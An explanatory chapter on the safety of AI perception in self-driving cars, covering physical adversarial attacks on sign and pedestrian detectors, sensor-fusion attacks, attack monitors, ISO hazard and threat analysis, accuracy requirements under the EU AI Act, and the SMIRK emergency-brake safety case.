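Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether three published attacks that make detectors miss stop signs fool the model and whether they endanger the vehicle. They printed the altered signs at full size, filmed them from a real road at distances of 45 down to 4 metres, and recorded how often four detectors found them in each of nine distance bands. They then simulated a car with a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and a conventional controller, and removed stop-sign detections to match the measured rates. The car made ten drives for each combination of attack, detector and speed (25, 30 or 35 mph).

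The miss rates below are averages over the nine distance bands. Those for ordinary signs follow from the detection rates in the paper.

| Detector | Misses, ordinary sign | Misses, altered sign | Drives past the stop line under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 66% | 71% | 0% |
| YOLOv3 (two attacks) | 44% | 53% | 0% |
| YOLOv5 | 26% | 41% | 0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0% | 5% | 0% |

The most successful attack had a 71.2% success rate against the model, but none of the attacks caused a violation because the tracker always registered the sign before the car had to brake. At 30 mph, for example, the car needs about 15 metres to stop, and under one of the attacks YOLOv3 still found the sign in 90.4% of images from 15 to 20 metres away. Nobody had designed the tracker to defend against altered signs, so in this case ordinary system design made up for model failures that its designers had not planned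 for.

The 71.2% figure overstates the contrast. YOLOv2 never detected an ordinary sign from more than 20 metres away, so it missed 66% of them without any attack, and the attack added only about 5 percentage points. The comparison also leaves out the cases in which the car ran ordinary signs, which were YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLOv3 at 35 mph. In those cases, the detector detected the sign too late for the tracker to compensate.

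With no violations in ten drives, the true violation rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The simulation also removed detections at random, so it understates the danger if a real altered sign causes the model to miss it many times in a row.

The car's braking limit also affected the result. In a further test with YOLOv5 at 35 mph, Wang and colleagues varied this limit and the tracker's settings. When the car could brake at up to 6 m/s², the published attack caused no violations with any tracker setting. With a limit of 3.4 m/s², the same attack on the same model caused violations in 20% to 50% of drives. The lower limit increases the stopping distance from about 20 metres to 36 metres, and the detector never found the altered sign from more than 35 metres away.

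### Attacks designed for the whole car

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the whole car, including its braking distance. The violation rate rose from 0% to an average of 72% across six combinations of detector and speed, with individual combinations ranging from 10% to 100%. The paper's figure of "around 70%" for this increase is in percentage points. The average miss rate over all distances rose only from 55% to 74%, but it rose from 31% to 69% at the distances where a detection decides whether the car stops in time.

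The group also tested an attack that hides a pedestrian, and the system gave much less protection against it, even before the attack was redesigned. The published version caused collisions in 47% of drives, and the redesigned version in 82%. Averages by speed and by detector show what helped against each version.

| Condition | Collisions, published attack | Collisions, redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|
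| 25 mph | 7% | 57% |
| 30 mph | 53% | 93% |
| 35 mph | 80% | 97% |
| YOLOv2 | 73% | 83% |
| YOLOv3 | 43% | 83% |
| YOLOv5 | 23% | 80% |

Driving at 25 instead of 35 mph prevented most collisions under the published attack, and so did replacing YOLOv2 with YOLOv5. Under the redesigned attack, YOLOv5 made almost no difference, but the lower speed still cut collisions from 97% to 57%. An attacker can tailor an attack to a particular detector, but a slower car still stops in a shorter distance. Each figure comes from only 30 drives, and the paper gives no collision rate for pedestrians without an attack, so some of these collisions might have happened anyway.

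System design therefore protects less against an attacker who knows the design. The redesigned attacks also relied on full knowledge of the detector, which an outsider would rarely have. Wang and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the attacks would work on real driving systems on the road.

### Commercial cars that remember signs

Some of the same researchers later tested commercial cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). They borrowed or rented four recent car models from the best-selling US brands and drove each towards altered stop signs and speed-limit signs on the roof of a parking structure. They had no access to the cars' software, so they used attacks developed on publicly available AI models. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign type, attack and source AI model, three times each.

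The attacks succeeded every time in two of the 30 combinations, both involving the stop-sign function of one car, and failed every time in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for transferring these attacks to other models or, in one case, to a car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had earlier reported that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial system. These results can both be right because success against one car does not reliably predict success against another.

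The researchers found a system feature that may explain part of the low success rate. They showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location, whereas an ordinary tracker usually drops an object within about three seconds of it disappearing from view.

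This kind of memory makes it harder to hide a real sign and easier to fake one. A hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could register the sign, whereas a faked sign needs to succeed only once. Suppose the car has m separate opportunities to register a sign, and either kind of attack succeeds at each one with probability x. Then

chance of hiding a sign = xᵐ

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

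With x at 50% and five opportunities, the chance of hiding a sign is 3% and the chance of faking one is 97%. The two attacks would look equally effective if they were tested only on the model.

Wang and colleagues applied a version of this calculation to a published pair of attacks, using success rates they measured outdoors on publicly available models. When the attacker knew the model, the calculated success rate was 45.1% for hiding a stop sign and 87.6% for faking one. For attacks transferred to other models, the figures were 12.4% and 64.2%. The drawback of remembering signs is therefore that a single false detection lasts until the car has passed the supposed sign, and may make the car brake for a sign that does not exist. Lowering a detection threshold involves a similar trade-off. Memory is also easier to use for signs than for pedestrians, who may have moved by the time the car arrives.

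The road test only weakly supports memory as the explanation. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the car that two attacks defeated had memory. The formula also treats the opportunities as independent. In the real cars, each attack succeeded in all three runs or in none, which suggests that success depended more on how well the attack matched the car than on chance at each moment. If so, memory would help less than the formula predicts.

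Three failed runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%, so the low overall rate is better supported than the result for any single combination. The cars also drove at only 5 mph for safety. At that speed a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so it has far more time to detect a sign. The test may overstate how well the cars would resist these attacks at normal speeds.

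### One attack on two sensors

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors so that one can compensate for another's errors. If an attack affects only the camera, the lidar may still detect the obstacle. This protection works only if the attacker cannot fool both sensors at once.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) showed in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* that a physical object can be designed so that both sensors miss it. They tested three types of object on the fusion software of two open-source driving systems, using 100 recorded road scenes for each type, and fooled the models at rates above 90%. They then simulated a car running one of the systems, Apollo, as it approached an altered traffic cone. The car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs but never hit a normal one. The 100 collisions imply, at 95% confidence, a true collision rate of at least 97% under those simulated conditions.

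The attack deliberately creates a common-cause failure. Measuring how often the camera and lidar fail together in ordinary traffic would not reveal this risk, because such objects do not occur there. Cao and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the fusion software in full, but attacks designed for one fusion algorithm also worked on others about 75% of the time. They also tested the attack physically, though they did not crash a real car. A real lidar missed a printed object in 107 of 108 frames, and in a miniature set-up both sensors missed the object in 85% to 90% of the positions tested.

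A separate emergency brake with radar might still stop the car, but Cao and colleagues argue that such brakes often fail to prevent crashes and that a sudden stop can cause a rear-end collision. Adding sensors does not rule out attacks either. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes later work that used a single object to attack camera, lidar and radar together.

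Some attacks defeat sensor fusion by disturbing only one sensor. The survey describes an attack on lidar that compromised all eight perception algorithms tested, including some that also used a camera. A second sensor provides a backup, but it also adds ways for the system to fail. When two sensors disagree, fusion software must determine which one to rely on, and an attacker can exploit that step. The sensors' data must also match in time. In another experiment in the survey, delaying the lidar by a single frame reduced a fusion detector's average precision by 88.5%.

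Fusion can still help despite these examples. Zhang and colleagues conclude from benchmark results that it makes systems more robust against attacks on a single sensor. An attack that ignores fusion may have no effect, but only 4 of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in their review had been tested against a system with fusion. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, another review with the same short title, found the same gap in research on defences. Of the 48 studies they examined, 16 proposed defences based on fusion, often without any evidence that the fusion software could handle the attack.

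Newer studies cover more types of sensors but have expanded less in the outcomes they measure. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies eight camera attacks and three radar attacks to recorded drives and measures the resulting errors in detection and depth. Such results can show which sensor combination is easier to disturb, but not whether a car would crash.

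### Detecting an attack

A runtime monitor could look for signs of an attack and trigger a fallback. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) developed such a monitor in *AD²*, after measuring how badly attacks affected two driving policies, TransFuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator. The attacks altered only the camera images, by blurring them, distorting them or adding phantom objects. In the worst case, TransFuser's driving score fell from 100 to 0.13 and Interfuser's from 74 to 1.5.

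Interfuser includes a safety controller that restricts what the car may do. It averaged a score of 57 across all 18 attack conditions, compared with 35 for TransFuser. Sahu and colleagues attribute this difference to the controller, although the two policies also differ in other ways. In normal driving, the controller made Interfuser stop unnecessarily so often that it ran out of time after completing 74% of the route.

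All these scores come from one 1,130-metre route, with one score per condition. Interfuser scored 100 under three of the attacks, higher than its score without an attack, so chance evidently has a large effect. The results show that camera attacks can cause severe failures even when the lidar works normally, but the ranking of individual attacks is unreliable.

The monitor compares overlapping views from three cameras and checks each view against the previous moment. On a different route from the one used for training, it classified all 4,450 test samples correctly as normal or as one of the three attacks. But it was trained on examples of those same attacks, and the test covered only attackers who did not know about the monitor. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how the monitor would handle new attacks or an attacker who designs around it.

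Even the rate of false alarms remains uncertain. The monitor raised none on the 1,780 normal samples in the test, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.17%. At twenty images a second, that would be about 120 false alarms an hour, too many for a system that stops the car at each one. Sahu and colleagues suggest switching to a backup controller when the monitor detects an attack, but leave this to future work. Their experiments therefore test whether the monitor recognises an attack, but not whether the car could then avoid the crash.

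## Hazard and threat analysis of what the model may get wrong

The experiments described so far started from failures that someone had already thought of, such as a dirty lens or an altered stop sign. Engineers have to identify such a case before they can test a braking car in it or add a part to deal with it. Hazard analysis is a structured search for ways a system could cause harm without an attacker, and threat analysis is a similar search for ways an attacker could make it cause harm. Carmakers base much of this work on standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Each standard covers different causes of harm, so an engineer who applies only one to the braking car will miss hazards covered by the others.

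### Four analyses of the braking car

ISO 26262 covers harm from faults in electrical and electronic parts. Engineers ask what would happen if each function of the car malfunctioned, then rate the result for severity (1 to 3), exposure (how common the dangerous situation is, 1 to 4) and controllability (how hard it is for people to avoid the harm, 1 to 3). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the standard's table for combining the ratings. Adding the three numbers gives the same results as the table. A total of 7 means level A, the lowest safety level, and 10 means level D, the highest. A total of 6 or less means "QM" (quality management), for which the standard sets no special safety requirements.

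Suppose the camera freezes and keeps sending its last image, which shows an empty road, while a woman crosses in plain view 60 metres ahead. An engineer might rate severity at 3 and exposure at 2. With an attentive driver, controllability is 1 and the total is 6, so the rating is QM. In a driverless car nobody can step in, so controllability is 3 and the total of 8 means level B. The model's confidence doesn't reveal the fault, because each repeated image looks normal. Engineers can solve this outside the model by having the camera number its images and the software slow the car when a number repeats. If the software takes a tenth of a second to react, the car travels 1.4 metres in that time.

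If the camera works but the model misses a woman because of her dark coat, no part has malfunctioned. ISO 26262 doesn't cover this case because it excludes a system's normal performance from its scope. ISO 21448 covers it under "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns systems that work as built but whose performance or specification is inadequate.

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, by Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at the car-parts maker Bosch (2024), traces such hazards along a chain of causes taken from the standard. For the braking car, the chain might start with training data that contain few people in dark clothes at night, which leaves the model weak at detecting dark figures against dark backgrounds. A dark coat against a dark wall triggers the weakness, the model reports no pedestrian, and the car doesn't brake. An error doesn't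 always lead to harm. In one of the paper's examples, a model encounters a new kind of sign that means stop. If it mistakes the sign for another one that also means stop, the car behaves correctly.

Abrecht and colleagues argue that engineers need to find the causes of a wrong output, because different causes call for different remedies. Low sun can make the model miss the woman just as the dark coat can, but more training images of dark coats won't help against low sun. When the coat is the cause, the misses persist from one image to the next, so driving more slowly would help little. A thermal camera is a better remedy because it registers body heat.

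Engineers who follow ISO 21448 sort driving scenarios into four areas, by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. As Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) explain in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, the aim is to reduce the risk in the two hazardous areas. An analyst who writes down the dark-coat case moves it from unknown to known, and the thermal camera is then meant to make it harmless. New hazards can also appear after a car goes on sale. In an example from Abrecht and colleagues, an older model would generally classify electric scooter riders as pedestrians. Tracking software that expected walking speed would then misjudge where the riders were going. The standard therefore also requires manufacturers to monitor their cars in operation.

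System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from the commands that control a system, here a car, rather than from faults or weaknesses. Engineers draw a diagram of everything that gives or receives commands, including the driver, and ask when each command would be unsafe. A brake command is unsafe if it is missing when a pedestrian is in the car's path, comes when nobody is there and a lorry is close behind, comes too late, or ends too soon. For each case, the engineers look for scenarios that could lead to it and write a rule to prevent it.

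Tests that count only whether the model detected a pedestrian can easily miss a brake command that ends too soon. Suppose the model detects a woman and the car brakes for one second, but she then passes behind a lamp post and the tracker drops her. If the brakes release for 0.3 seconds, the car travels about 1.8 metres further before stopping. The error here is that the planner treats "no pedestrian reported" as "no pedestrian there", although the model may only have stopped detecting her. A suitable design change is to make the car keep braking until it has positive evidence that its path is clear.

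Engineers analyze attacks using ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles. They list what needs protection, such as the model's output. They then describe how an attacker could interfere with it and rate the impact and feasibility of each attack. For example, someone might put up a printed pattern beside a crossing that stops the model from detecting people in front of it. As in the attack experiments, engineers can't tell from the model's error rate on test images how often this will happen. A radar would help because printed patterns don't affect it, but an attacker could use an object designed to fool both the camera and the radar.

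Hazard and threat analyses can conflict. A rule to keep braking until the path is clear protects a pedestrian behind a lamp post, but it also lets an attacker stop traffic for as long as a cardboard figure stands in the road. Teams that do the two analyses separately may each approve a change that makes the other team's problem worse.

### Current editions and the addition for AI

All of these standards are in their first edition except ISO 26262, whose second edition ISO published in December 2018. A draft of Part 8 of the next edition went out for a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026, according to ISO's project listing. ISO published ISO 21448 in June 2022 and, in July 2026, listed a revision at the working-draft stage. ISO and SAE International, an engineering association, jointly published ISO/SAE 21434 in August 2021. In the presentation *ISO/SAE 21434 2nd edition*, Krzeszewski (2025)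 expected work on the second edition to start in 2026 and take at least three years. STPA is a method, not a standard, so it has no official edition.

None of the three standards was written mainly for trained models. In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a "publicly available specification" for AI in road vehicles. It covers harm from inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI components. Abbaspour and colleagues say it complements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

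The main additions concern data and changes to the model. Engineers must link each safety requirement for the AI to requirements for its dataset, in both directions. If the braking car has to detect people in dark clothes on unlit streets, the training and test data must contain enough of them, correctly labelled. If many of those labels turn out to be missing, engineers can use the link to find which safety requirement has lost its evidence. The AI system also needs new approval after any modification, before it returns to operation. This precaution is sensible because, in the simulator experiment, further training of a driving network could make the whole car less safe.

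### Rating hazards and threats together

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) combines the analyses from ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434 in one workflow and applies it to camera perception in cars that drive themselves at least part of the time. Both analyses start from the same description of the system. Engineers then identify hazards and threats side by side, rate them, and decide on safety goals and countermeasures.

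They rated five limitations of neural networks:

- poor generalisation, meaning failures on data unlike the training data;
- inefficiency, which can delay the output;
- lack of explainability, which makes faults hard to find;
- implausible outputs, such as pedestrians floating in mid-air;
- lack of robustness against small or deliberate changes to the input.

Poor generalisation is a serious problem in both analyses. In the hazard analysis, the car fails to detect an object in unfamiliar conditions and collides with it, causing a fatal injury. The corresponding entry in the threat analysis is as follows.

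| Item | Entry for poor generalisation |
|---|---|
| What is affected | Behaviour of the neural network |
| Threat | An unseen object makes the model fail |
| Impact | High, because of the crash hazard |
| Feasibility | Medium, because the input is rare |
| Risk | High |
| Response | More varied training data, and detection of unfamiliar inputs |

The feasibility rating is questionable because the rarity of strange objects limits accidents but not attacks. A better measure would be how much effort an attacker needs to make or buy such an object.

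The hazard and threat analyses differ most clearly on implausible outputs. Pavlitska and colleagues consider the effect of these outputs on safety relatively low but see a higher security risk, which they rate as medium, because an attacker could mislead the car by inserting an object that makes no physical sense. The lower safety rating depends partly on the assumption that a driver may be able to regain control. For attacks on robustness, they assume that no driver is available, as in a fully self-driving car. The same assumption would raise the controllability score for implausible outputs from 2 to 3, adding a point to the hazard total and perhaps narrowing the difference between the two analyses.

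Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that all the ratings are their own judgements, unsupported by accident data or a wider panel of experts. Their choice of what to protect is also inconsistent. They set aside the training process as not directly affected by the five limitations, but rate manipulated training images as a high risk. The workflow is useful for collecting such assumptions where others can challenge them, but its ratings are not measurements of risk.

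#### Separate requirements in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2023 guidance on machine learning sets separate objectives for safety and security assessments. Mezzi, Papotti and colleagues (2024) report in *Risks of uncertainty propagation in AI-augmented security pipelines* that objective SA-01 requires a safety assessment of every AI-based system or subsystem. Objective IS-01 requires applicants to identify information-security risks that affect safety, including risks to the datasets. For a camera that guides an aircraft to a runway, the safety assessment would consider hazards such as fog, and the security assessment would consider threats such as tampering with the training images.

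Separate assessments let specialists use criteria suited to their own field, and they have a reason to compare results because the security objective focuses on safety. Mezzi and colleagues worry more that assessing each subsystem alone hides how errors combine. They illustrate this with software that detects and repairs security flaws. Its published detection rate was 86% and its repair rate was 44%, so about 38% of the flaws should be repaired. When they allowed for uncertainty about the detection rate, that share could be as low as 3%.

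That figure is very pessimistic because it uses a 7% detection rate, the lowest among 115 publications, for a tool whose own published rate was much higher. The general point still applies to perception. If a detector finds between 80% and 95% of pedestrians and a tracker correctly follows between 90% and 99% of those, together they detect and correctly follow between 72% and 94% of pedestrians. That range is wider than the range for either part alone.

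### When a QM component creates a hazard

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm argue that a component with a QM rating can still affect safety, although engineers often treat the rating as proof that it can't. Their example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A perception component checks whether the car is on a suitable road. On a similar road close to a motorway, it misidentifies the road as the motorway, and the feature offers to take over. The driver accepts, and the car computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits another vehicle.

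Under ISO 26262, the researchers rated a wrong decision about the road at 2 each for severity, exposure and controllability. The total of 6 makes the component QM, which requires no special safety work, and they note that the driver is responsible for using the feature only where it is safe. ISO 21448 requires more analysis of the same error because its initial screening excludes exposure. Any hazard that could injure someone and that people cannot always control needs a further assessment of the remaining risk.

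The design change in this example is to confirm the car's location with several kinds of sensor before offering the feature. Abbaspour and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that the remaining risk was too high, so the example shows that a QM component can be dangerous but not how often this happens. The example is still convincing because the driver is a weak safeguard and, trusting the car's offer, may not know that the road is unsuitable.

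The braking car could have a similar weakness. Suppose a small program lowers the detection threshold when it classifies the scene as dark. An engineer might rate the program QM because it does not control the brakes. But if it misclassifies dusk as daylight, the threshold stays high and the model may discard a correct but uncertain detection of the woman, even though both the program and the detector are working as designed.

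### Deriving an accuracy target

A system-level target limits how often the whole product may cause harm. Abbaspour and colleagues describe several principles for choosing one, such as requiring the new system to be at least as good as the one it replaces. Engineers then divide the target among the components, test whether each meets its share, and tighten the requirements if the total risk is too high. For the hands-off feature, the paper uses an illustrative limit of one undesired event per million kilometres.

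Under one of the paper's requirements, the perception component may make at most one wrong decision about the road in ten hours, and at least 99% of its decisions must be correct. At 100 km/h, the first limit allows one error per 1,000 kilometres. To meet the overall limit, the rest of the system must prevent all but one in 1,000 of those errors from causing an undesired event. The component computes at least five confidence scores a second, or 180,000 in ten hours. If each score counts as a decision, 99% accuracy allows 1,800 errors in that time. The paper offers its figures only as a proof of concept, but the mismatch shows that an accuracy percentage means little until engineers define what counts as a decision.

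For the braking car, engineers can use the accident formula from reliability theory to calculate the allowable failure rate from the allowable collision rate. With the earlier figures, a limit of one collision in ten million hours and a rate of one dangerous encounter in a hundred hours, the model and its backup may fail together in at most one encounter in 100,000. The table uses the earlier assumption that one in a hundred of the model's misses lasts for the whole approach.

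| Lasting misses that the backup fails to catch | Allowed chance of a lasting miss | Recall the model needs per image |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no backup) | 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 90% |

The accuracy the model needs therefore depends on the system around it. With a very good backup, a model that misses ten times as many pedestrians per image can meet the same target. This supports the claim that a less accurate model in a better system can be safer, but only as a calculation, because it assumes that one miss in a hundred lasts for the whole approach. If the share were one in ten, the model with the 10% backup would need 99.9% recall instead of 99%. Engineers would have to measure the share of misses that last for the whole approach before relying on any row of the table.

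#### Why engineers find this difficult

To set a target, engineers have to state what the model must recognise and under what conditions. Abrecht and colleagues, writing from their experience at Bosch and with feedback from other safety experts, consider a complete description practically impossible. A planner can represent a crossing as lanes, signs and road users, but a camera image also depends on light, weather, colours and textures, which combine in practically endless ways. Engineers can require the model to work "at night in rain", but that phrase covers many scenes that vary widely in difficulty.

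*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) describes a "semantic gap" between what people intend a system to do and what they specify. A driver knows that a child chasing a ball may run into the road, even if no requirement covers that case. With conventional software, engineers can break a requirement down until each piece describes an operation in the code. A trained model has no separate piece of code for recognizing a child, so its developers express much of the requirement through examples and labels.

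Developers who train a model to avoid the most harmful errors, as in some of the simulation studies, must also decide how much worse some errors are than others. Abrecht and colleagues suggest giving dangerous cases more weight or including more of them in the training data. For example, if missing a pedestrian at 50 km/h is ten times as harmful as missing one at walking pace, developers could give that error ten times the weight. They would have to choose that number by judging the harm, because they cannot determine it from accuracy measurements.

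### Who decides what is accurate enough

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" but sets no number. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, first decides what level is appropriate. The provider must state which metrics it used and justify them. In most cases it may assess its own compliance, though certain systems need approval from an outside body. Market authorities can later challenge the provider's decision.

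The Act leaves cars, trains and aircraft largely to their own approval rules, so this requirement applies more directly to a tumour detector than to the braking car. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues use software that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. If two moles in 1,000 are malignant, a program that labels every mole harmless is 99.8% accurate but detects no cancer.

The choice between two useful detectors is harder. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have melanoma. Detector A misses 2 of them and raises 100 false alarms, while detector B misses 8 and raises 20. Detector B is more accurate, at 97.2% against 89.8%. If a miss is as harmful as U false alarms, A causes less harm when 2U + 100 is smaller than 8U + 20, that is, when U is greater than about 13. Doctors, patients and hospital managers may disagree about U, and some ethicists reject weighing a death against extra examinations.

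The right threshold also depends on the detector's role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that software replacing a dermatologist should perform better than dermatologists do, while lower performance may be enough for software that only supplements visits to a family doctor. The same model could therefore be acceptable in one role and dangerous in another, which is another reason to set accuracy targets for a system and not for a model alone.

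European standards bodies were still drafting a standard on accuracy and robustness in January 2026. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to describe how to choose and document metrics, and to leave the acceptable level of error to providers and ultimately to regulators. Precise thresholds for every use would be impractical, but without them the company selling the product makes the first judgement about how much harm is acceptable. Outsiders will struggle to check that judgement if the company publishes only a combined score, so the researchers recommend reporting each metric separately.

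### Whether analysis works

The best argument for analysis is that it can reveal combinations of failures that testers would rarely encounter. If the model and its backup fail together once in ten million hours, even a large test fleet could take more than a year to record it. An analyst who asks what could defeat both the camera and the radar might think of a likely cause in an afternoon, and a team could stage it on a test track the next day. Test driving remains necessary because it can uncover causes that no analyst imagined.

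Published analyses show how easily experts can miss hazards or reach different ratings. Abrecht and colleagues began with nine safety concerns about neural networks, then reorganised and extended them to fourteen after discussions with other experts. Part of the increase comes from splitting broad concerns into narrower ones, but the original list was also incomplete. In the hands-off example, the total of 6 is the highest that counts as QM. If a second analyst had rated any one of severity, exposure or controllability one step higher, the result would have been level A, and the component would also have needed special safety work under ISO 26262.

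Using measurements does not remove this reliance on judgement. Burton and Herd note that safety arguments combine measurements with qualitative reasoning, so it is often unclear what level of remaining risk they establish. Some methods calculate confidence in a whole argument, but they need a confidence value for each part, and experts often have to supply those values themselves. When Burton and Herd wrote in 2023, the industry had not agreed which methods were sufficient to evaluate a safety-critical model.

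A more fundamental objection is that analysis can produce paperwork without changing what anyone believes. The safety researcher Drew Rae and colleagues use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that reassure people but had no real chance of changing their minds. The QM rating of the hands-off feature illustrates the danger. If the driver is responsible for every misuse, a team can dismiss the hazard without finding out how often the car misidentifies the road, and the rating would be the same even if the perception component were very poor.

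Defenders of analysis can reply that the fault lies in how people carry it out. When Abbaspour and colleagues analysed the same feature under ISO 21448, they derived a new requirement for several kinds of sensor. Burton and Herd describe a further safeguard, in which engineers write a separate argument about how far others should trust the safety argument. The engineers must list the remaining doubts and explain why these are too small to matter. This gives a reviewer something specific to challenge, although a team could write the second argument as mechanically as the first.

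The reply is only partly convincing, because the hands-off example was constructed to make a point and does not show what happens in a company with a deadline. A manufacturer could test its own practice by recording which design decisions changed after each analysis and comparing the listed hazards with later incidents. The analysis also needs to happen early, because once the manufacturer has finalized the braking car's sensors, engineers who identify the dark-coat problem can record the need for a thermal camera but may not be able to add one.

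## Complete safety cases

Hazard and threat analyses give engineers a list of dangers and a set of measures against them. The engineers must then convince an assessor that the measures are sufficient, so they write a safety case, which is an evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### From top claim to evidence

Engineers begin a safety case with one top claim and split it into smaller claims until they can support each with evidence. Many draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which has standard symbols for claims, assumptions and evidence. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, provides a ready-made tree for a trained component. For a pedestrian detector, it looks roughly like this:

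- Top claim: the detector meets its safety requirements throughout the operating domain.
  - The requirements are the right ones (evidence: hazard analysis, formal inspections of the written requirements).
  - The training and test data are good enough (evidence: data requirements, checks of the images and labels).
  - The developers trained the model properly (evidence: a log of their decisions, their own test results).
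  - The finished model meets the requirements (evidence: tests by a separate team on images the developers never used).
  - The detector still meets them inside the car (evidence: drives with the whole system, a log of known errors).

AMLAS calls for 34 documents, datasets and other items. Only two, the test results from the developers and from a separate team, directly measure the model's accuracy on images. Even these results need support from other claims. For example, if the test images contain no dark coats, a recall of 99% is no evidence that the model can detect someone wearing one.

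### SMIRK, a pedestrian brake with a public safety case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to an emergency brake called SMIRK, which exists only in a driving simulator. They published the code, the images and the whole argument. The safety case covers the trained component and assumes that the hazard analysis gave it the right requirements.

SMIRK brakes only if several checks pass. A radar must first detect an object that the car would hit within four seconds. A YOLOv5 detector must then find a pedestrian in the latest camera image. Next, a runtime monitor compares the area around the reported pedestrian with the training images, and simple rules exclude impossible cases such as a flying pedestrian. If any check fails, SMIRK leaves the braking to the driver. The radar therefore cannot compensate when the detector misses a pedestrian. It might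 register the woman in the dark coat, but the car would not brake for her unless the detector recognised her too.

This design follows from the hazard analysis, in which the researchers judged that a driver could usually brake for a pedestrian SMIRK had missed, but could do almost nothing if the car braked hard for no reason.

The operating domain is deliberately limited to a single-lane country road with clear markings, in dry daylight, at speeds up to 70 km/h and with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian may be present, who must be upright and either standing still or moving in a straight line at a steady speed below 15 km/h.

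#### What the model met alone

A separate team tested the detector on 208,884 simulated images. The images showed a businesswoman, a boy and a construction worker, none of whom appeared in the training images. The table lists the four requirements on errors.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
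| False alarms per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first row understates the detector's performance because the calculation divides by all images, including those with no pedestrian. Of the images with a pedestrian, the detector found the pedestrian in 99.9% on its own and in 98.0% with the monitor.

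The detector's largest position error within 80 metres was 12.8 centimetres, against a limit of 50. The recognition software had to process ten images a second, or one every 100 milliseconds, and the slowest image took 51.6 milliseconds.

The detector alone met every requirement except the one on false alarms. With the monitor it met that one too, and Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK satisfied them all. However, the paper gives two limits for the last row of the table, the share of sequences with two or more misses. The limit is 1% in the written requirement but 3% in the results tables. The version with the monitor has a rate of 2.3%, which fails the written requirement, so neither version meets all the requirements as written.

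#### What the monitor changed

The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests that an object is unlike the training data. Within 80 metres, it cut false alarms from 330 to 23 but raised misses from 210 to 2,972, adding nine misses for each false alarm removed.

The trade-off is worse than it looks from those totals, because about half of the original false alarms were real children with badly fitting boxes around them, and braking for them would have been correct. Most of the others were pyramids, which the monitor rejected every time.

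All the additional misses occurred within 50 metres, and 92% involved the construction worker, whose miss rate rose from 0.08% to 3.8%. The training images showed two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, so the monitor probably treated his work clothes as unfamiliar. The misses also came in clusters. The share of five-image sequences with two or more misses was six times the roughly 0.4% expected if misses were independent.

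A monitor that rejects unfamiliar people is dangerous if the car then does not brake, but it could be useful if the car slows down for unfamiliar objects. Borg and colleagues did not choose to slow the car because they wanted to prevent unnecessary braking.

#### Tests of the whole system

The researchers then ran 38 simulated scenarios, 25 with a pedestrian in the car's path and 13 with a geometric object such as a cone. They repeated all 38 with each number changed at random by up to 10%. In the 25 original pedestrian scenarios, including the four with the construction worker, SMIRK braked at the first image after the radar's alarm. It never braked for a geometric object. Four scenarios are too few to rule out a problem that affected about 4% of the construction worker's images, but they show that SMIRK can still brake when it misses a pedestrian in single images.

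The car still hit two of the 25 pedestrians. One started 20 metres ahead and ran towards the car, which had hardly slowed from 58 km/h when it hit her. The other was 15 metres ahead, and braking reduced the car's speed from 40 to 11 km/h. Both tests counted as passes because the criterion was whether SMIRK braked, not whether it prevented the collision. A more accurate detector would not have helped, since the existing one had recognised both pedestrians at the first opportunity.

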